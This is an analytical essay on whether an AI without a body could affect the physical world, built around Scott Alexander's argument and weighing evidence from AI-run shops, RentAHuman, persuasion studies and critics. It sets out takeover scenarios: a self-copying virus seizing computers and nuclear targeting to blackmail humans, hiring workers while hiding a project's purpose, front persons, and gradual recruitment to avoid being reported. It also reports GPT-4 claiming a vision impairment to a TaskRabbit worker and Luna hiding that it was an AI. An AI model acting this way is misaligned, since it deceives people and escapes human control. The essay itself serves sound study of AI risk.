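# "No Physical Substrate, No Problem": how an AI without a body could affect the world

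## The objection and Alexander's answer

"No Physical Substrate, No Problem" is a 2015 post by the American psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander on his blog, Slate Star Codex. It is about one narrow question in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could endanger people, which is what an AI could do to the physical world if it had no body, only computers to run on and a connection for sending and receiving information. As the title indicates, Alexander rejects the argument, which seems obvious to some people, that a program without arms can do very little and so there is not much reason to fear it until someone builds it a robot.

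The strongest version of the objection is that a program produces only information, such as text on a screen, sound from a loudspeaker or data on a cable. This information can't lift, weld or shoot anything unless somebody acts on it or connects the computer to a machine that moves. People can therefore refuse at every point where the AI's output would turn into something physical, and they can also cut the electricity.

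On this view, the danger lies in what people choose to hand over. A Bangor University researcher takes roughly that position in The Conversation's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*. The researcher grants that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but says this depends "in large part" on humans giving it "executive control". If the danger depends only in large part on that decision, some of it may arise without anyone making it.

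### Substrate, body and intermediary

The word "substrate" in the title is a little misleading, because every AI has one. A mind's substrate is the physical stuff it runs on, which is neurons in a human and chips in an AI. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, distinguish the hardware an artificial agent needs from embodiment, which means "spatial presence in the physical world". The AI in Alexander's title lacks a body, meaning parts under its direct control that move things, such as limbs or robot arms. It therefore has to rely on intermediaries, which are people, firms or machines that physically carry out what it asks for, pays for or commands.

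A machine can change from an intermediary into a body. If an AI orders goods from a warehouse, the warehouse's robots are intermediaries, and the owner can cancel the order. If the AI takes over the robots' controls, they become its body for as long as it controls them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, use the term "physical AI" for robots, drones and other systems that act on the world directly. They think the cost and supply of human labor limit what humanity can build, and that such machines could remove those limits. An AI that works through hired people still faces those limits, so a body would be useful to it even if Alexander is right.

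A separate dispute is about whether an AI needs a body to become capable. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *beyond hyperanthropomorphism* reads it as claiming that a language model trained on internet text will never be a powerful agent that gets things done, though an AI trained in a robot body could be. If that is correct, Alexander's argument has no application, because no AI without a body would be competent enough to matter. Ma and Narayanan disagree. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes and learning from experience, and argue that an agent could have all four in a purely digital environment, provided that its symbols have consistent meanings fixed by something outside them. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, since a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to make. The objection that concerns Alexander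 grants that the AI is clever but holds that it would have no means of acting on the physical world.

### The setting in 2015

Tegmark reported in *Wozniak concerned about AI* (March 24, 2015) that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had joined a growing group of technology pioneers who thought people should not dismiss concerns about AI. Bill Gates had been the last to join before him. Wozniak had long rejected the idea that machines might overtake human ability within decades, but recent progress had led him to consider it.

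The reaction was often impatient. On April 8, 2015, TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* grouped Wozniak with Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Gates as people who were "poisoning the well" over something they did not understand. It said they had confused real technical progress with Hollywood's idea of intelligent machines. The writer Ramez Naam similarly objected that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. Alexander quoted Naam in another post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, and answered that AI researchers, including some leaders in the field, had been instrumental in raising the issue.

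That argument was about who had the standing to worry. A reader could accept that serious researchers were concerned and still ask how a program in a data center was supposed to hurt anyone.

### The argument in four premises

Alexander explained his reasoning on this point in a long essay, *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), loosely adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is a mind much more intelligent than any human. The FAQ is an introduction for newcomers and relies more on vivid comparison than on data. Alexander wanted to know how well such writing works, so in *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) he asked his readers to read essays on AI risk and answer questions about them before he promoted an essay of his own.

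Reconstructed from the FAQ rather than from the 2015 post, the argument has four premises:

1. Whoever wants a physical act done need not perform it. Other people, or machines that other people have built, can carry it out.
2. Money moves people to act, and so do words, whether as persuasion or as threat.
3. Money and words both travel over a network.
4. A sufficiently capable AI could supply both.

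It follows that a bodiless AI could bring about physical acts.

Hardly anyone would dispute that people act on others' behalf, or that payments and messages cross networks. Ordering furniture online relies on both. An AI that nobody allows to communicate is an exception, but according to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, such an AI would be safe and useless. Money and words move some people, some of the time, while others refuse, ask who is paying, or call the police. An AI without a body can affect the world as long as somebody complies, though the number who comply and what they are willing to do will limit how large the effects can get.

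The argument depends mostly on the claim that an AI could supply the money and the words. In the FAQ, Alexander supports this claim by reasoning about what a very intelligent mind ought to be able to do. He had no such mind to observe in 2016.

Alexander accepts that software only emits information and that people stand between that information and the physical world, but he disputes that this gives them a veto over what an AI does. A person can refuse a request only if they see a reason to, and a courier with a parcel or a technician with a work order usually sees none.

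### The human among the lions

The relevant part of the FAQ begins with an objection from an imagined doubter. However clever the AI is, the doubter says, it is "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". If an enemy government used it to invent weapons, the problem would be the government. The doubter asks why anyone should think the AI itself would have any chance of taking over the world, even if it wanted to.

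Alexander answers by comparing people with lions. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, whose only advantage is intelligence. Yet people keep lions in zoos, hunt them for sport and hold them close to extinction. He contrasts this with a tiger's advantage over a lion, which is a matter of degree; enough lions could probably overcome a tiger, but no number of them could work out what humans are doing to them. A superintelligence as far beyond people as people are beyond lions might have the same kind of advantage.

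Alexander raises an obvious objection to this comparison himself in the next question. Human civilization is dangerous to lions, but a single human among them with nothing to build from dies quickly. Perhaps thousands of superintelligences with plenty of time and material could dominate humanity, but a single one on a server might be in the same position as that lone human.

Alexander replies that the AI would have something the human among the lions lacks, "the entire context of human civilization and technology". The human would have to start by making a spear, while the AI would find factories, banks, laboratories and armies already running, with staff who understand language. This seems to be the strongest argument in the FAQ, partly because the human among the lions has a perfectly good body and it doesn't help, a detail Alexander does not dwell on. The outcome depends on whether there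 is anything nearby to act through. However, the comparison cannot show how readily people would let an AI act through them, and it fails in at least one respect, because the AI would depend on humans for electricity and the human does not depend on lions in this way.

Alexander then divides the AI's opportunities into social and technological manipulation. He argues that persuasion is a skill, though a different one from proving theorems, and he rejects the common picture of AIs as good at mathematics but hopeless with people. A mind far beyond ours might match or exceed the "charming sociopaths" who win friends and followers without normal human emotions. It might understand the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiated with. He also suggests that a pattern of buzzes and hums might put listeners into a state in which they obeyed any request. He admits that this sounds silly to him, and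 the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

On the technological side, Alexander notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had an internet connection, and he sees no reason to expect that the first superintelligence would lack one. In his example, the superintelligence writes a virus that infects every computer in the world and fills their spare memory with partial copies of itself, which join up into complete copies. It then controls all the world's computers, including those that target nuclear weapons. It uses those to force humans to negotiate, and bargains for enough resources to set up its own industrial base. At that point, Alexander writes, its advantage over humans is like the advantage humans have over lions.

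Every step of this scenario is supposition. Alexander gives no evidence that one virus could reach every computer, or that it would reach the ones that target nuclear weapons. The scenario is still informative because even the technological route depends on people. The AI gets its industrial base when frightened humans hand over the resources, and only after that could it begin to manage without them.

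Both halves of the case end with the lower-bound argument that a superintelligence could do at least what the most successful humans have done with the same means. By this reasoning, a superintelligent persuader could achieve at least as much as Hitler, and a superintelligent programmer with internet access could achieve at least as much as Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin.

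### How much the answer has to show

"An AI without a body could affect the world" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one reading may do nothing for another:

- A bodiless AI could cause some physical effects.
- It could cause large physical effects against people's wishes.
- It could take lasting control and do without people altogether.

Taken literally, the objection denies all three, since a program that cannot move anything cannot cause even a small effect. One email that leads to one delivery is enough to refute this. But people who say that a bodiless AI is harmless usually mean that it could not do great damage if people did not want it to. Answering them requires showing that an AI could have large effects against people's wishes, but not that it could gain lasting control. Alexander argues for lasting control anyway because the FAQ is about whether an AI could take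 over the world, so his example continues past blackmail to an industrial base.

Later versions of the exchange contain the same mixture. *Memetic Judo #2*, a post that offers a guide to answering people who are unworried by an AI without a body, opens with an imagined speaker who holds that view. The speaker says that the AI's options for affecting the real world are very limited, that it could not plot human extinction from inside the internet, and that it would probably not turn on people while it needed them to maintain its servers and power supply. The last claim is about motive as much as ability. An AI capable of enormous harm could still hold back because it needed the people it would be harming, so showing that it could hire or persuade them would not answer that part of the objection.

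The post also assumes less than Alexander does. Its AI has the abilities of a human expert in most fields, works fast, and can copy itself. The writer deliberately leaves out superintelligence because many readers would dispute it.

The shortest reply in *Memetic Judo #2* comes from Karl von Wendt, who argues that if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a human dictator, since a dictator cannot invade another country alone. This answers the idea that power comes from muscle, but it does less to explain where a dictator's power does come from. A dictator already has soldiers and officials who obey, while an AI that had just begun sending messages would still have to find people to act for it.

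By 2016 the reply was familiar enough that opponents included it when they described the view. *Superintelligence*, a sceptical talk on the website Idle Words, summarises the alarmist case as one in which a machine pursues its goals "by manipulating humans" or by using their bodies as raw material.

Ma and Narayanan's paper contains a tamer version, meant to illustrate intelligence rather than danger. They imagine a language model on a server that can browse the internet, keep files as memory and write its own tools. Its task is to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and data processing, compares the earnings from each, and expands the profitable ones. When it can't do something, such as transfer money or get past a website's bot detection, it asks a human to do it. They argue that the agent could then complete tasks as complex as the human could. But they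 stipulate that the human is cooperative and follows every direct instruction, and they treat computing power as practically free. A real AI without a body would have to pay for its computing and find people who had their own reasons to do what it asked.

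## Money and hired people

An AI would need money to hire people for physical work. So far, AI agents have been much better at hiring people than at earning the money to pay them.

### A fortune from a forum post

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander uses Satoshi Nakamoto as his example of getting money. In his telling, Nakamoto set aside a personal store of Bitcoin, then posted its design to a cryptography forum. He says the design was so good that everyone started using it, and Nakamoto became a multibillionaire. Alexander stresses that Nakamoto was not superintelligent and had no resources except the ability to make one forum post.

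The story supports part of his case, since nobody in it had met Nakamoto and it made no difference whether Nakamoto had a body. But it is weaker as a lower bound on the harm an AI could do, because Nakamoto seems to have spent almost none of the money, on hiring people or anything else. A common estimate of the holding is a million bitcoins, worth about $6.8 billion when the currency was nine years old. Bitcoin did have physical effects, since people filled warehouses with computers to earn new coins, but they did this for their own profit and Nakamoto did not direct them.

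Nakamoto's success was also probably due in part to luck and timing, since plenty of clever people have published designs on the internet and very few became billionaires. A more intelligent mind could not count on the same luck and timing. An AI could make many attempts at once, but how much that would help depends on how often such attempts succeed, which cannot be estimated from one famous success. Nakamoto was presumably a human with a legal name, who could have opened a bank account or rented a building when useful. An AI with the same coins would still need somebody to do those things.

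Another suggestion is that a very capable AI would make money by trading. One sceptic objects that high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is already competitive and requires expensive equipment close to the exchanges. The sceptic estimates that an AI with the entire market to itself would make only a billion or two dollars a year, or about 0.001% of an $85 trillion world economy (more precisely, 0.0012% to 0.0024%). However, the world economy is the right comparison only for somebody who wants to take over the world, which the sceptic defines as capturing a quarter of its output, or about $21 trillion a year. For somebody who wants to hire people, the relevant comparison is a salary, and $1 billion would pay 20,000 people $50,000 each for a year.

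An AI could also make money without trading. In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a 2014 thread on the forum LessWrong, one contributor thought an AI could get its resources legally by running a very successful business. Another imagined it using many invented names to take online freelance jobs and collect advertising income from a hundred blogs. These were guesses that nobody could test at the time.

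### Shops run by AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried the business version on a small scale in Project Vend, where AI agents ran vending machines. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed substantial human support even after it gave them new tools and better business logic. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the AI safety startup Andon Labs, said that earlier vending agents kept buying without understanding how close they were to bankruptcy. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that one machine that Andon Labs set up went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

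In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a larger project and opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also decided the shop needed staff, posted job listings, held phone interviews and chose whom to hire, according to Andon Labs' account in blooloop. Two people took full-time jobs there.

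Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot relayed a report by the news site SFGate from a visitor who found the shop without customers and losing money fast.

In a second experiment, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn. Mona gives the staff instructions over the messaging service Slack. Within about a month of opening in mid-April, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins.

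The café's finances remained poor after the first month, even though much of the early spending had been on one-off setup costs. Tuutti reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the AI model equalled or exceeded the takings, leaving nothing to pay for coffee or wages.

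An Andon Labs employee blamed the repeated orders on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order drops out of that window, Mona no longer takes it into account. Better memory might fix this, but a café is probably a poor business for an AI because it depends on people walking past. An agent that sold software would avoid rent and spoiled food. These shops are therefore weak evidence about what the most capable AI could earn online. They are more useful as evidence about hiring, since both agents hired people through ordinary job advertisements, although with money from Andon Labs.

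### Two hundred employees

An AI with $10 million a year could pay 200 people $50,000 each, or somewhat fewer people after payroll taxes, rent and equipment.

Even if none of the 200 knew the purpose of their work, they could do many ordinary-looking jobs, such as renting warehouses, forwarding parcels, installing servers, photographing buildings, driving vans and assembling equipment from instructions. A few could be laboratory technicians following a written procedure. But 200 people is only about as many as a medium-sized company employs, and governments do not usually see such companies as a threat. The group could not hold a building against the police or run a modern chip factory, and many would presumably leave or report the job if it began to look criminal.

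Hiding a project's purpose from workers would also make them less useful. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on Mona's order of 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. They could correct the plan because they knew what a café was for. A worker who has been told only to put 120 eggs in an oven has less reason to object. An AI that splits a project into meaningless pieces to hide its purpose would lose most of these corrections, so it would have to be right the first time much more often than Mona is.

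The number of workers matters less if the AI can give them something powerful to make. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* repeats a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order. It then needs only one person, whom it has paid, blackmailed or fooled, to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The difficult part is designing molecules that would do what the AI wants, and hiring more couriers would not help with that.

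### Hiring through RentAHuman

An AI can hire somebody for an afternoon without running a company. On February 1, 2026, the software engineer Alex Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can pay people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when the job is done. Agents can connect to the site through software, so they can make job offers without a person typing them in.

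At least one agent seems to have used such a service much as one would expect from Alexander's argument. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a human to deliver more. The company's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator mentions trials in which agents hire workers and spend money, including an AI-managed laundromat.

It is harder to tell how often this happens. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that somebody signed up. Early on, when the site claimed to have more than 70,000 people, researchers found just 83 visible profiles, according to Landes in *Rent-a-Human*. A $40 post-office pickup attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it.

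Two audits looked at the job listings instead. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 that were publicly visible on February 20. The site marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker slots filled, apparently because a requester can close a listing even if nobody has done the job. Software had posted 99 of the 303, though a person may have been behind any of these, since people can also write programs that post listings.

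By May 31 the marketplace was larger, though people still seemed to be posting most of the work. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings, nearly all from RentAHuman. The requester was labeled "human" on 676 listings and labeled as an agent or bot on 72, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Three quarters of the agent-or-bot listings called for physical action, compared with 45% of the human ones, although research fieldwork alone made up a large part of the agent-or-bot group.

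The labels are not very reliable. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that all 99 listings posted by software were labelled "human", so the 676 may include some agents. The 72 may also include people, since requesters or platforms assign the labels, which YeckehZaare notes do not prove that an AI acted independently. Neither audit shows how many jobs an AI has thought of, paid for and had done without a person directing it, and on this evidence the number could be quite small.

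The cause seems to be the requesters rather than a shortage of willing workers. The 303 listings in February typically offered $25 per worker and had attracted 50,953 applications. One of the auditors applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) had a similar experience and earned nothing.

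### Who signs the lease

Regular pay involves contracts, and so far a company has taken these on for the AI. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary, PYMNTS reports, and Andon Labs took on the lease. Andon Labs also formally employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

The same was true when Luna moved to fire an employee. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Stan reported that the employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026).

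Liability is another problem. In InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), an academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asks who would be to blame if a customer of the AI-run café got food poisoning. Landlords, banks and suppliers have a similar reason to want a person or company they can sue, so they may ask who they are really dealing with.

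These obstacles matter most to an AI whose owner wants to obey the law. An AI acting in secret would care about a lawsuit only because of the attention it could draw, but it would still need accounts and contracts in somebody's name. It might try to hire a person to provide that name. Mehta and Deshkumar found four listings on RentAHuman for work that involved impersonating someone, at a typical rate of $60 an hour. Those listings came through the part of the site built for human users, so they are evidence that people try to buy this service, but only indirect evidence that an AI could.

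Workers may also ask who they are working for, and AI systems have already avoided answering. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. In an older case from 2023, during a safety test before its release, OpenAI's GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Testers had set the task and were prompting the model along the way, so the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 would have looked for a person to hire on its own, but it does show that the model could easily get past one worker's question.

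An AI might not need to lie to hire people, since many already translate documents, test websites and deliver parcels for clients they never meet. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see only the task description and have no reliable way to tell whether a human or an AI is employing them.

An AI with money could hire people for some jobs much more easily than for others. A sceptic in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* argued that an AI in charge of a corporation could negotiate a merger but could not hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas, because people obey a chief executive only within the accepted role. Another contributor replied that an AI running a company like Google could buy robot manufacturers without explaining itself, and outsiders would invent plausible reasons for it. Both seem right. People will do work that looks normal for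 money, and even quite strange work can look normal when a rich company pays for it, but openly murderous work is much harder to buy.

Most of the paperwork needs only one cooperative person. The thread imagines people who think they have found a generous investor, whom they know only from emails and a convincing voice on the phone. One of them could register a company, open its bank account and sign the lease, and would have an ordinary answer if anyone asked where the money came from.

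## Persuasion and leadership

Money mostly buys ordinary work, but people also do dangerous or unpaid things because somebody has persuaded them to. An AI that could persuade people in this way would need less money and could ask them to do much more than make a delivery.

Persuasion can mean changing someone's opinion of a tax, getting them to sign a petition or hand over a password, or running an organization whose members carry out orders they dislike. These are very different, because a person can agree with a speech and do nothing about it, or obey an order they don't believe in because they would lose their job if they refused. Proof that AI changes opinions is therefore only weak evidence that it could get people to act, and even weaker evidence that it could lead them.

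### Hitler as a lower bound

In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander uses Hitler as his example of a persuader. He says Hitler won control of a continent through his gift for speaking and his grasp of his listeners' worst prejudices, and asks why anyone would expect a superintelligence to do worse than a far less skilled human. The example suits his argument because Hitler did not personally overpower anybody, and most of the people who fought for him had never met him.

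However, oratory explains only part of Hitler's rise. He tried to seize power in Munich in 1923 and went to prison. His party won less than 3% of the vote in the German election of May 1928 and 37% in July 1932. His speaking had presumably not improved enough to explain that increase. Between the two elections, the Great Depression had begun and millions of Germans had lost their jobs.

Even winning 37% of the vote did not make Hitler chancellor. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him in January 1933, after a few conservative politicians assured Hindenburg that they could control him. By then the Nazi party also had hundreds of thousands of uniformed men who fought its opponents in the streets. The chancellorship gave Hitler control of a state, and he used its army, not persuasion, to take over Poland and much of the rest of the continent.

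The lower-bound argument compares minds that have the same means, and a bodiless AI would start with no party, street fighters or office. Alexander could reply that Hitler started without them too. The party had a few dozen members when Hitler joined in 1919, and he gained most of the rest by talking. That is fair, but he spoke in person, in beer halls, as a war veteran among other veterans. An AI could invent a biography and put a face on a screen, and that might be enough until its followers wanted to meet it in person.

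The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would be at least as persuasive as Hitler, which is probably the easiest part to accept. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting superhuman persuasion well before AI is superhuman at general intelligence. Altman has an interest in making impressive forecasts, but experiments have begun to support this one. It is much less clear how far persuasive skill alone would take an AI without Hitler's circumstances.

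### One success in 10,000

People remember Hitler because he succeeded. Germany in the 1920s had plenty of other agitators, but nobody cites the ones who failed as examples of what talk can do. Suppose that 10,000 people (an invented number) had equal gifts and one of them took over a country. That would prove that someone with those gifts can do it, but the next person with the same gifts would still have only a 1 in 10,000 chance. A better speaker would have better odds, but nobody knows how much better, and the improvement could be small if the outcome depends mainly on economic depressions and weak presidents.

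The best reply is that an AI can try many times, since a thousand copies of it can run in a hundred countries, while a human agitator has only one life. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 10%. With 10,000 attempts, it is about 63%.

But the attempts would not be independent. If the authorities noticed after 100 failures and stopped the rest, the AI would have had only about a 1% chance of success. The attempts would also depend on the same historical conditions. Suppose an agitator can succeed only during a crisis, that there is a 10% chance of one, and that each attempt made during a crisis has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each attempt still has a 1 in 10,000 chance overall, but 1,000 attempts now have only about a 6% chance of producing a success. Even a million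 attempts could not raise this above 10%, the chance of a crisis. The AI could improve its odds by spreading its attempts over many years and countries, if nobody caught it in the meantime.

Some failed attempts alert people more than others. A failed uprising quickly makes the news, while most people who get a strange email delete it and forget it. Trying many times should therefore help an AI a lot when it wants a small favor from somebody, and much less when it wants to lead a mass movement.

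### Hawking's cat

Maciej Cegłowski, the web developer who gave the 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence gives anyone much power over the unwilling. He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behavior and could spend his whole career studying feline motivation, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, "there's nothing Hawking can do about it". Cegłowski expects the objection that choosing a disabled man is cheating, and replies that an AI on a server would also lack a body at first and would have to talk to people to achieve its goals.

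Cegłowski then extends the argument to Einstein, whom he describes as burly and muscular. Einstein's intelligence would not help him with his cat, and he would have to use force. Groups do not always do better. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns mounted on trucks, but the birds scattered, and in Cegłowski's telling they won. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retells the talk's story of Hawking's cat with approval.

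The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, pointed out in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that people are more social than cats and often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. This makes people easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail using only text or speech. An AI that needed to get a cat into a carrier could hire someone on TaskRabbit to do it.

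That seems right, and the real Hawking could have asked somebody for help too. But in Cegłowski's comparison people are the cats, so the AI would have to find its helpers among the people it was trying to control. It probably could, because people, unlike cats, often take money to act against each other. The cat argument is much stronger against an AI that everybody has decided to resist than against one that needs a few helpers.

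Cegłowski also warns that a mind far more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat. This was a reasonable worry in 2016. Since then, developers have trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and these models are rather good at talking to people, though a future AI built in some other way might not be.

MIRI's reply to the emu example is that repeated encounters favor the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and later with traps, poison and birth control. But the rats never worked out who was setting the traps, whereas people who survived an AI's first failed campaign could investigate it, warn each other and shut down the computers. An early defeat could therefore hurt the AI far more than the emus hurt Australia.

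Another story in Cegłowski's talk is hard to reconcile with his cat example. He used to drive home at night listening to a radio program about conspiracy theories, and he would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was an "incredibly persuadable person". A voice on the radio had changed what he believed, which no speech could do to a cat. However, he doesn't describe acting on the belief.

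He then praises Alexander's own essay about "epistemic learned helplessness". As a young man, Alexander read alternative histories by various cranks and found each one convincing, then read the rebuttals and found them convincing too. He decided that he was so easily persuaded that he couldn't trust his own judgment about such things. Someone who has learned this lesson might lose every argument with an AI and still not do anything it asked.

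The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in a passage quoted in *levels of superpersuasion*. He is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. The post tends to agree, and suggests that an AI could convince someone in five minutes that 2 + 2 = 4, but not that they should kill their own grandmother. Most of what an AI would want from people falls between these two in difficulty. Ten words or five minutes is also a strict limit, since human recruiters for violent groups can take months.

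### Opinions, signatures and donations

The largest experiments so far have measured opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to move people toward an assigned position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with written statements on a 100-point scale before and after. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people about 12 points further than the control group. Many of them could have gone from 50 to 62, so the result does not mean that 12% changed sides.

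The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In one of the experiments, GPT-4o was about 40% more persuasive in conversation than with a single 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to it remained. Participants were paid and had agreed to take part, which an AI contacting strangers could not count on. But they could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven turns on average.

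Hackenburg and colleagues found that adapting the models to individual participants added less than half a point on average, so the models did not rely on understanding each person's hopes and fears, which is how the FAQ described an AI persuading people. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. With that instruction, the best version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

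The results also bear on whether a more intelligent AI would be much more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by more than three points. One small open model rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose among its possible replies by predicting how far each would change the person's mind. A persuasive AI might therefore not have to be very large or generally intelligent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could be more persuasive.

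*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two newer studies that measured people's actions. In both, AI tried to get people to sign real petitions on topics such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. In the first, people who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, or about 128 extra signatures for every 1,000 conversations. This effect is comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier experiments, and larger than many of them.

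The same work found no correlation between effects on attitudes and on behavior, so a conversation that does more to change someone's mind is not reliably better at getting a signature. This is a good reason not to treat the 12 points in the UK opinion experiments as a forecast of what people would do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) set AI against professional canvassers, whose job is to change minds through long conversations. In one experiment, the AI and a canvassing firm competed to persuade people to donate real money to charity. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistent performer in their earlier studies, and instructed it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They concluded that AI's advantage over the experts in changing attitudes extended to getting people to donate. Text probably puts canvassers at a disadvantage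 because they can't use their voices and faces. The result is therefore less informative about whether an AI could match an orator in a crowded hall, but an AI without a body would do much of its persuading in text anyway.

An AI might be a little less persuasive if people knew it was an AI. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of persuasion experiments, labeling an argument as AI-generated can make it less persuasive, though it often still works.

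Signing a petition and giving to charity are also easy, legal and respectable, so the evidence supports the claim that AI can get ordinary people to do small things they have no strong reason to refuse. It doesn't show whether AI could persuade them to rob a laboratory, and universities are unlikely to approve an experiment to test that.

Averages could still understate the danger, because an AI would not need to persuade the average person. Suppose one person in 100,000 would do something seriously harmful after a long conversation with a persuasive AI. A million conversations would find ten such people, but some of the other 999,990 might report the AI. It could reduce that risk by starting with harmless topics and asking for more only when somebody seemed willing, as human recruiters do. This would take longer, but software can hold many conversations at once.

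### Followers and command

To lead a movement, an AI would need more than a few people who each did one thing for it. *AI Deception* (2023) distinguishes hard power, which works by coercion, from soft power, which works through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion. Its examples of soft power include AI girlfriends and boyfriends, and religions led by AI. Its evidence for the religions is that AI systems had already given sermons. This is rather thin, since people can listen to a machine's sermon out of curiosity and feel no loyalty to it afterwards.

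People do become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days. But the users who complained were defending something they enjoyed using, and it is easier to get people to do that than to follow orders.

To command an organization, a leader has to get people to do things they would not have chosen, and to keep doing them when the work is dull or frightening. The leader also has to find out whether they did it, reward or punish them, and settle their quarrels. An AI could talk to every member every day, while a human leader of a large group has to rely on lieutenants, who filter the information that passes between the leader and the members. But members who knew their leader only as messages on a screen could not easily tell it from an impostor,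 and a rival could claim to speak for it.

The AI managers in San Francisco and Stockholm give instructions to staff, but they have authority only because Andon Labs gave it to them. Human managers usually get theirs the same way, from whoever owns the company. To command people, an AI might therefore do better to persuade someone who already controls an organization than to build a following of its own.

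*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an AI with superhuman persuasion could have great influence, especially where a few people hold most of the power. Hitler's career fits this better than the FAQ's account suggests. After years of speeches to crowds, he became chancellor because a few politicians persuaded the elderly president to appoint him.

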